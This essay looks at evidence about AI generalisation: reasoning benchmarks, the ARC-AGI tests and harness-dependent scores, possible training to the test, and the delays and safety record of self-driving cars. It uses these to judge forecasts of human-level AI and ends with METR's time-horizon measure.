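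Lake and Baroni, whose early experiments Marcus cited against neural networks, later showed that a standard kind of network could learn to combine parts, but only after training on that skill. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), they taught people nonsense words, some standing for coloured circles and others for operations such as "three times". People interpreted new combinations correctly about 80% of the time. A network trained on a long series of such miniature languages did about as well.

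To test whether rewording matters, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024). Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though the strongest hardly changed. Adding an irrelevant clause reduced accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones. Across problems with such clauses, accuracy fell by 17.5% for o1-preview, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, and by about 65% for the weakest model.

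Those models have been superseded, and GPT-6 Astra now solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. But a high score on hard problems doesn't measure how reliably a model handles altered versions of them. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) slightly changed each of 279 difficult competition problems so that the usual method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points for o1-mini and by 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some models applied the method they had learned for the original problem without checking whether it still worked. Developers usually publish a single score for each test when they launch a model, so outsiders can't easily tell how far newer models have overcome this problem.

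### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

In June 2025 another Apple team made the broader claim that language models trained to reason at length had not developed general problem-solving skills for planning (*The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues). The team tested models on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary language models did best on the easiest puzzles and reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size both failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had room for more. Supplying the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help.

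Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude. He later said that he had meant it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he raised three objections that other people took seriously:

- A tower of *n* discs needs at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 discs, so a model that has to write out every move runs out of space.
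- Some of the river-crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, have no solution, and the researchers had counted the models' answers as failures.
- Models that failed to list the moves could write a short program that produced them.

The objection that some river-crossing puzzles had no solution is correct. The objection about output space holds for a Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, but accuracy had already collapsed at around ten discs, which take 1,023 moves. At ten tokens a move, that answer would fill about 10,000 of the 64,000 tokens available. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran the tests for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still struggled with towers of about eight discs even when they could work in stages, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the tests included only solvable puzzles.

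Small errors explain part of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time, and 32,767 moves practically never. A person writing out the moves by hand would also make mistakes, but would probably notice and correct them. Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had solved a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a small model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. They also supplied the strategy, so their result shows that the system could carry out a plan reliably, not that it could find one. The original experiment did not separate these abilities.

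### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

We could keep collecting failures and fixes like these without learning whether the systems were becoming more general. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A system that recognises new photographs of cats after seeing thousands of others generalises locally. One that can make coffee in any kitchen generalises broadly, across a category of situations that its makers couldn't foresee. People go further and handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met. In 2019, Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI had arguably not reached broad generalisation.

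Skill alone doesn't reveal the degree. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, but a programmer can put the skill into a machine directly. This is why Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for each task:

efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

One measure of a system's intelligence is the skill it reaches on a task divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience, taken as a weighted average over many tasks. Suppose two systems start with prior knowledge worth 10 units and reach the same level at a new card game. If one needs 90 units of experience and the other 9,990, their totals are 100 and 10,000, so the first scores 100 times as high on that game.

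The ARC-AGI tests are meant to apply the idea. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule, such as removing everything except the largest shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles assume only ideas that children have by about the age of four, such as that objects persist. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, combines several rules in each puzzle, and people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds.

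ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* notes that people who had never seen the games solved all 135. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good first-time player needed by the number the AI needed, and squaring the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 1%. The score for each level is capped at 100%.

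The squared penalty for extra actions makes the scores easy to misread. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester would have scored 48%, whereas Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, says that people reliably get more than 90%. The estimate is that low because the standard at launch was the second-best of ten players, and someone who needs 44% more actions than that player on every level scores 48%.

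### How the scores rose

In 2020, the best program in a public contest solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models bigger hardly helped. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), models that answer without reasoning first still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which worked through a problem at length before answering. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was solving 97.5% of the puzzles.

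This history supports part of the sceptics' case and weakens the rest. They were right that training larger networks on more text would not supply the missing ability. But about five years after Chollet published the test, working products were using an idea that did. In 2017 he had written that deep learning models could not program or do anything else that requires reasoning, however much data they had. *ARC-AGI-3*, which he worked on, describes the new models' reasoning as excellent and says their coding tools have found a large market.

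Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also rose, but faster. The best score reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) was 3%, in May 2025. ARC Prize reported that in December Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6%, and the company Poetiq got 54% from Gemini 3 Pro by having it repeatedly check and improve its answers. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives 90.4% for that model in July 2026, and OpenAI's own table gives 95% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

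On ARC-AGI-3, the scores under the foundation's standard conditions were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (March 2026) | 0.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

In March these games looked like a fundamental barrier, but less than six months later AI systems had mostly overcome it. Even almost complete failure on them was therefore weak evidence that human-level AI was far away.

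### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% on the hidden games in the standard harness and 99.9% on the same games in another, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software around a model, which determines what it can use and remember. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense a long history. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort, since Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard harness.

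TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects mainly to press coverage, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. However, any developer can use the adapter's features. In a similar dispute in July, Chollet accepted general settings that a company had not developed for the test and that all its customers could use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By that rule, 99.9% is a legitimate result for the whole system, but it cannot be compared with scores from the standard harness.

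The July dispute shows that a model can have an ability and still fail to show it in a test. The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI compared this to making the model work out the game anew each time. Different settings, which kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. These settings contained no information about any game, so the skill behind the higher score must have come from the model.

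Other help only hides a missing ability. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had already figured out the game. Any failure could be blamed on the test conditions, so someone who says an AI failed only for that reason should be able to name a general change that makes it succeed on tasks that neither they nor the AI have seen.

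ARC Prize does not call Astra's result general intelligence, even with the higher score. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much real work is open-ended and requires judgement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection to Chollet's whole approach, that it may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Tiny specialised networks support this objection. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes one with 7 million weights that solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 but could do nothing else.

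The score also leaves out most of what Chollet's definition includes. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, which the foundation had not expected of an AI that solved the games. But the number of actions measures only experience within a game. Chollet's formula also divides by the knowledge and experience a system starts with, and a model trained on trillions of words starts with far more than a person does. Astra has matched people in how quickly it learns these games, but not in how much total experience it needs.

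### People are brittle too

Defenders of deep learning reply that people also fail when a problem changes slightly, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. The safe option was chosen by 72% when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22% when it was described as letting 400 die, which is the same outcome. Around the same time, French researchers told 97 young pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. 76 of them calculated an answer from the numbers, a mistake at least as bad as the kiwi one. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that images altered to fool networks also led people to make more mistakes when they saw them for less than a tenth of a second.

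These results rule out the argument that any sensitivity to wording proves a lack of understanding. They also cast doubt on a claim by Chollet and colleagues that today's models reason well only in fields their training covers, while human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. In a 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox, students had to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. When the rule concerned the legal drinking age, 73% chose correctly, but none did when the same logical problem used letters and numbers.

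But people handle some unfamiliar cases better than these systems do. The volunteers who labelled the new ImageNet photographs did as well as on the old ones, and a professional who had lost to the trick that beat KataGo would soon stop losing to it. People often recover from a mistake after one explanation, whereas KataGo kept losing even after its developers had trained it on many examples. How quickly a system recovers may therefore be a better measure of its generality than how often it first fails.

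### Wider coverage or growing generality

Each of these weaknesses shrank when developers trained on more varied data, so the improvements may show only that fewer cases are now unfamiliar. The ARC tests kept their scored puzzles secret to rule this out, but secrecy isn't enough when the public puzzles resemble the hidden ones. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The hidden puzzles then closely resemble some of the training data.

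Chollet and colleagues believe something like this happened with the first two tests, by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC codes for green (3) and magenta (6), although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The researchers couldn't tell how much this had helped.

Claude Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 raised the same suspicion, because Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied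 that one bad game could be chance, and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Ning agreed that the gains extended beyond the ARC-AGI-3 format, but said they were much smaller outside it.

A mixture of the two explanations fits this pattern better than either alone. If training covered only the test format, Opus 5 shouldn't have improved on Witness at all, and if it had only become more general, the two gains should have been closer in size. Training on one kind of task can raise test scores without making a system general. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a small network Cognizant trained only on ARC data solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles but 17% of ARC-AGI-2. The leading models solve more than 90% of both and can also write software and prove theorems. They have become more general in a practical sense, but a good part of their progress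 on any famous test probably comes from training for tasks like it.

A test could separate these explanations by using unpublished formats. Several independent groups would each design one, check that ordinary people can handle it, and run it on models that had finished training beforehand, with their normal memory features on. They would compare the scores with those on an established format that people find equally hard. If progress consists mostly of coverage, scores should fall sharply on every new format and recover only in models trained after its release. If models are becoming more general, the initial drop should shrink with each generation, and a model should improve within a single session about as quickly as a person does.

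The launch of ARC-AGI-3 was a rough version of this test, and the result supported the coverage explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had solved 98% of ARC-AGI-1, scored 0.37% on the new games, although the harness may have accounted for some of the drop. Astra later did far better, but the format had already been public for more than five months. ARC Prize is now working on its next generation of tests, whose format will be new to Astra's successors at launch.

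## What the delays in self-driving cars show

Self-driving cars meet unfamiliar situations on ordinary roads every day, so nobody has to design them as tests. Sceptics often cite driving as a precedent for human-level AI. Engineers built impressive cars early and companies promised a finished product by about 2020, but rare situations then delayed it for years. If AI for intellectual work follows the same course, the dates its developers predict are also too early.

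### Early demonstrations and the promises of 2015 to 2019

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849-mile trip, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency, offered a million dollars for a driverless run across 142 miles of desert, and the best vehicle travelled about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google hired several of the engineers involved and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo.

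By 2015 test cars could handle much of everyday traffic, and people close to the work began to give dates.

| Who and when | Aim or prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16 | In 2020 nearly everyone who wanted to travel by car still needed a driver |
| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of driverless cars in a ride service by 2021 | Ford closed the company developing them in 2022 |
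| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | In 2021 people still drove nearly all of them |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars, joining from 2020, enough for a million trips a day | About 71,000 paid trips a day in March 2026 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | First public robotaxi rides in June 2025 |

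Some insiders were more cautious. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself anywhere in any conditions, and nobody has built one in the almost ten years since.

### Crashes, closures and growth

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers hadn't planned for people crossing outside marked crossings. The employee behind the wheel was looking at her phone. Uber sold its self-driving division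 in 2020.

Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive said that profitable driverless cars in large numbers were still a long way off.

A year later, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

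Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by March 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. On average, the number doubled roughly every six and a half months.

Cruise failed while Waymo grew, although both used deep learning on the same streets. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared their early driverless trips in San Francisco with those of human Uber drivers. Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles than the human drivers, and Cruise had far more. The samples were small, about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but the results suggest that Cruise's problems were partly specific to the company.

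### The service in late 2026

Waymo now operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Other counts list 13 areas because some of the cities are next to each other. Waymo's fleet had at least 3,800 cars in September, according to The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026).

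Waymo's most complete public figures come from California, where it has to file them with the state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, though the total for July to September was 3% lower than in the previous quarter. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in the quarter, 47.9% of them without a passenger.

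People still help self-driving cars through remote assistance. When a car can't determine how to proceed, it stops, and an employee elsewhere gives it information or advice. Hubbard notes that Waymo recorded 161,824 such stops in California during the quarter, about 4 for every 100 rides or one every 206 miles. The employees make mistakes too. In January 2026, a Waymo stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote worker had wrongly told it that no children were present, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*.

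American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars had often slowed or stopped for these buses and then driven past. The Austin school district alone counted 19 cases. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 and formally recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December. On 9 November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the change had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The National Transportation Safety Board has its own investigation (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school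 in Santa Monica in January.

Tesla runs a smaller service in five Texas cities. It added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November. By mid-November Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless use in Texas, compared with Waymo's 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), but a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. A day after the Cybercab's launch, NHTSA said it was evaluating the rollout, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*. In the four driverless Cybercab crashes reported so far, the cars were moving at no more than about 5 miles an hour, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Tesla keeps its robotaxis slow and off freeways, so these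 crashes are little evidence of how the cars would perform at higher speeds.

### The long tail

Handling the long tail took the longest. These are the many rare situations that together account for much of the difficulty of a real task. Each is unlikely on a given trip, but a large fleet meets some of them every day. In 2025 and 2026 Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, held up traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks and drove into flooded streets in Texas and Georgia, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

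Roadworks have proved especially hard because crews arrange the cones, signs and closed lanes differently at every site. In the spring of 2026 Waymo's software repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways. The company stopped freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and resumed the rides at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

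These failures came after a repair, as KataGo's later defeats did. The repair evidently didn't cover all the variations on a known problem. A person who has learned what a closed road is can recognise one marked with barrels, tape or a parked lorry.

### Why each further nine is expensive

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Karpathy, who led AI work at Tesla for five years, has said that each further nine takes about the same amount of work.

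Suppose a test car meets a situation it can't handle once every 100 miles, and that twenty kinds of situation cause 90% of these failures. After engineers have dealt with all twenty, the car fails once every 1,000 miles. Another twenty kinds cause 90% of the remaining failures, and dealing with those takes as much work and brings the car to one failure every 10,000 miles. The engineers need six such rounds in total to reach one failure every 100 million miles, roughly the distance Americans drive for each road death. At two years per round, that takes twelve years.

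A passenger would hardly notice most of that progress. On a ten-mile ride, the chance of a failure is about 10% at the start, 1% after the first round and 0.1% after the second. The car therefore seems finished after four years, even though eight years of work remain.

Later rounds of fixing rare failures may also take more work than earlier ones. A situation that occurs once in a million miles takes ten times as much driving to find as one that occurs once in 100,000. There may also be more kinds of situation to handle, with two hundred in the next round instead of twenty. On the other hand, engineers can simulate rare events, and a network that learned the general idea of a closed road would handle many kinds of closure. How fast engineers can work through the rare situations therefore depends partly on how well the system generalises.

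### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Even a self-driving car that is already safe enough has to drive a very long way before its maker can prove it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated the distance in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

Imagine a driverless fleet that is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. If *n* is the distance it drives, in hundreds of millions of miles, we would expect 1.09 × *n* deaths, and the chance of none at all is:

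chance of no deaths = *e*^(−1.09 × *n*)

For 100 million miles, this probability is about 34%. A fleet no safer than human drivers could easily drive that far without killing anyone, so a clean record would prove little. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, its operator needs a distance that an equally dangerous fleet would have only a 5% chance of driving without a death. Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, 1.09 × *n* must equal 3, so *n* is about 2.75, or 275 million miles without a death.

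A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover this distance. If one person died along the way, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles instead. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on about 96 deaths. Developers also keep changing the software, and after a major change it isn't obvious that the miles driven before it still count as evidence.

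Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 220.6 million by the end of March 2026. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million around the middle of the year. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a row of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the national death rate counts every death regardless of fault. That rate also covers freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all, so its record can't yet show whether its death rate is higher or lower than that of human drivers.

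Minor crashes provide evidence much sooner than serious ones. The company's paper *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) points out that minor crashes are far more frequent, and that a large difference between two drivers takes fewer miles to detect than a small one.

### Waymo's record compared with human drivers

Waymo's researchers have published comparisons of its cars with human drivers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A later one covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

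On its safety page, Waymo extends the comparison to the 220.6 million miles it had driven by March 2026. The researchers take Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records in the same areas. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymos drive most, because some districts are more dangerous. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the human figure for injuries.

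| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |

The results don't depend heavily on the adjustment. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.66, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower. Waymo had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 50, and luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The usual 95% range for a count of 3 extends up to about 9, and even 9 crashes would be 82% fewer than human drivers would have had.

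In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo also found that Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have features such as automatic braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

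According to Quartz (2026), critics want more evaluations by outsiders because most of the data come from Waymo or its partners. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the figures don't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. The comparison cannot adjust fully for the time of day, and remote staff helped with some of the driving it covers. Above all, it leaves out freeways, where California found Waymo's cars to be an "imminent hazard". The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver is therefore strong for city streets the company has mapped, but it doesn't cover freeways, where the cars have recently had the most trouble.

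### How far intellectual work resembles driving

Sceptics argue that driving looked nearly solved long before it was, because demonstrations left out rare situations, and that AI for intellectual work looks nearly solved today for the same reason. They also claim that this work has its own long tail of rare situations, and that AI will have to be about as reliable as a driver before it can take over. If all this is true, we should expect a similar delay.

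The history supports the claim about demonstrations. In a 2016 video, Tesla showed a car driving itself and said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who now heads Tesla's AI software, testified in 2022 that engineers had mapped the route in advance and that drivers had taken over during practice runs.

Companies have less control over how chatbots appear to perform than over a demonstration of a self-driving car, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and publish the failures. The closer equivalent of a demonstration is a test score. Lee (2026) argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most AI tests use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a real workplace, tasks depend on one another, goals change along the way and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A system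 can therefore do very well on the tests and still be unable to do the messier parts of the work.

Intellectual work clearly has a long tail of rare cases. A payroll clerk mostly repeats the same calculation, but occasionally an employee moves abroad in the middle of the tax year, dies while still owed holiday pay or turns out to have worked under two names. Each kind of case is rare, but a sizeable firm gets one of them every few weeks. The tail of intellectual work as a whole is probably longer than that of driving, which is a single job with published rules and only a few possible actions at any moment. Teenagers learn to drive in tens of hours. Human-level AI in the broad sense would have to handle the rare cases in thousands of jobs.

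The analogy with self-driving cars is weakest on reliability. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet every second and can't take back a mistake, whereas an AI system that drafts a contract can check the draft, start again or leave it for a lawyer to correct. Suppose a system writes a working program 70% of the time and automatic tests catch every failure. If the attempts are independent, allowing three of them raises the success rate to 97.3% without improving the system. An employer may also accept a cheap assistant that gets one task in fifty wrong, but no city would accept taxis that crashed that often.

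This difference doesn't apply to all work. Retrying helps only when someone or something can recognise a bad answer, and an error in a legal opinion may go unnoticed for years. A doctor who prescribes a drug or an engineer who signs off a bridge must be as reliable as a driver. Small errors also add up over long projects, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi tests. The tolerance for errors therefore makes the loose remote-work definition of human-level AI easier to meet than the broad one.

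Automating driving also involves obstacles that automating most office work does not. The car has to react within a fraction of a second using an onboard computer, while a system in a data centre can spend hours on one problem. A taxi company also needs vehicles, sensors, depots and charging points, and in California it needs a permit for each expansion. The state took Waymo off its freeways in November over incidents in which nobody was hurt. A software company can send a new bookkeeping program to every customer on the same day, though law and medicine also have regulators.

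Deep learning isn't solely responsible for the delay either, or for Waymo's success. For much of this period, developers used networks mainly to recognise objects and relied on hand-written rules for many driving decisions. Uber's software, for example, failed to allow for a pedestrian away from a crossing partly because of how its designers had written it.

### Late, but not impossible

Waymo's partial success counts against the strongest sceptical claim, that a machine without human understanding cannot cope with an open world. City traffic is a good test because people break rules, react to one another and do things that no training set contains. Landgrebe and Smith's account of complex systems implies that a machine should be unreliable there, yet Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the districts it serves. They could reply that the company has mapped those districts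 in detail and keeps human helpers on call, and that no car yet drives everywhere. Those points are true, but they concern how much territory the cars can cover and how much help they need, and don't show that machines can never cope with an open world.

The same record supports the milder claim that human-level AI will arrive later than its developers promise, and lets us roughly estimate how much later. In 2015 and 2016, the promise was self-driving cars in about five years. Eleven years later, driverless taxis serve parts of some American cities, and neither Waymo nor Tesla offers driverless rides on a freeway. The wait has already been more than twice as long as promised. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. If they are wrong by the same factor, it would take about two to nine years.

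Self-driving cars are only one technology, so the ratio of their actual to promised development time is a poor guide to how late other AI will be. That ratio is also still growing, because nobody has yet delivered what the companies promised in 2016. Intellectual work might take longer to automate because it is much broader, or less time because more mistakes are acceptable. But a sceptic who expects a promised four years to become fifty needs a reason other than the delays in driving.

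## Whether fast progress on tests shows that human-level AI is near

Optimists point to test results that have improved steadily for years, obstacles that AI overcame soon after people identified them, and signs that AI now speeds up AI research. Their case doesn't depend on promises like those about driverless cars.

The best-known trend comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Lee reports that the model behind the original ChatGPT could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

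The trend continued even though its main source changed. In late November 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text before the later stages of training. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at this than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between had come from those later stages and from models that reason before they answer. Optimists can infer that when one source of improvement runs out, researchers find another. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test text.

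Karnofsky (2025) writes in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that until about 2015 anyone could name simple things that people did easily and AI did badly, such as recognising an object in a picture, transcribing speech or working out what an ambiguous sentence meant. By January 2025 AI matched people on the standard tests of all three, and researchers struggled to design any test that stayed hard for long. Karnofsky concluded that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits. ARC-AGI-3 scores, which rose from almost nothing to 62.7% within six months, fit his account. But his evidence comes mostly from tests, and people can only test abilities they know how to score.

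Optimists have a reason to expect faster progress than the trend alone implies, because AI helps with AI research. A better model can do more of the coding and experiments needed to build its successor, which then arrives sooner and can do even more of that work. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with how long human experts take to do each task. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve relating each agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

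An AI with a three-hour horizon fails half the tasks in METR's collection that take people three hours, and the collection consists mainly of programming and research problems. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI can do every three-hour task. It also doesn't measure how long the AI works, since the AI may finish such a task in ten minutes.

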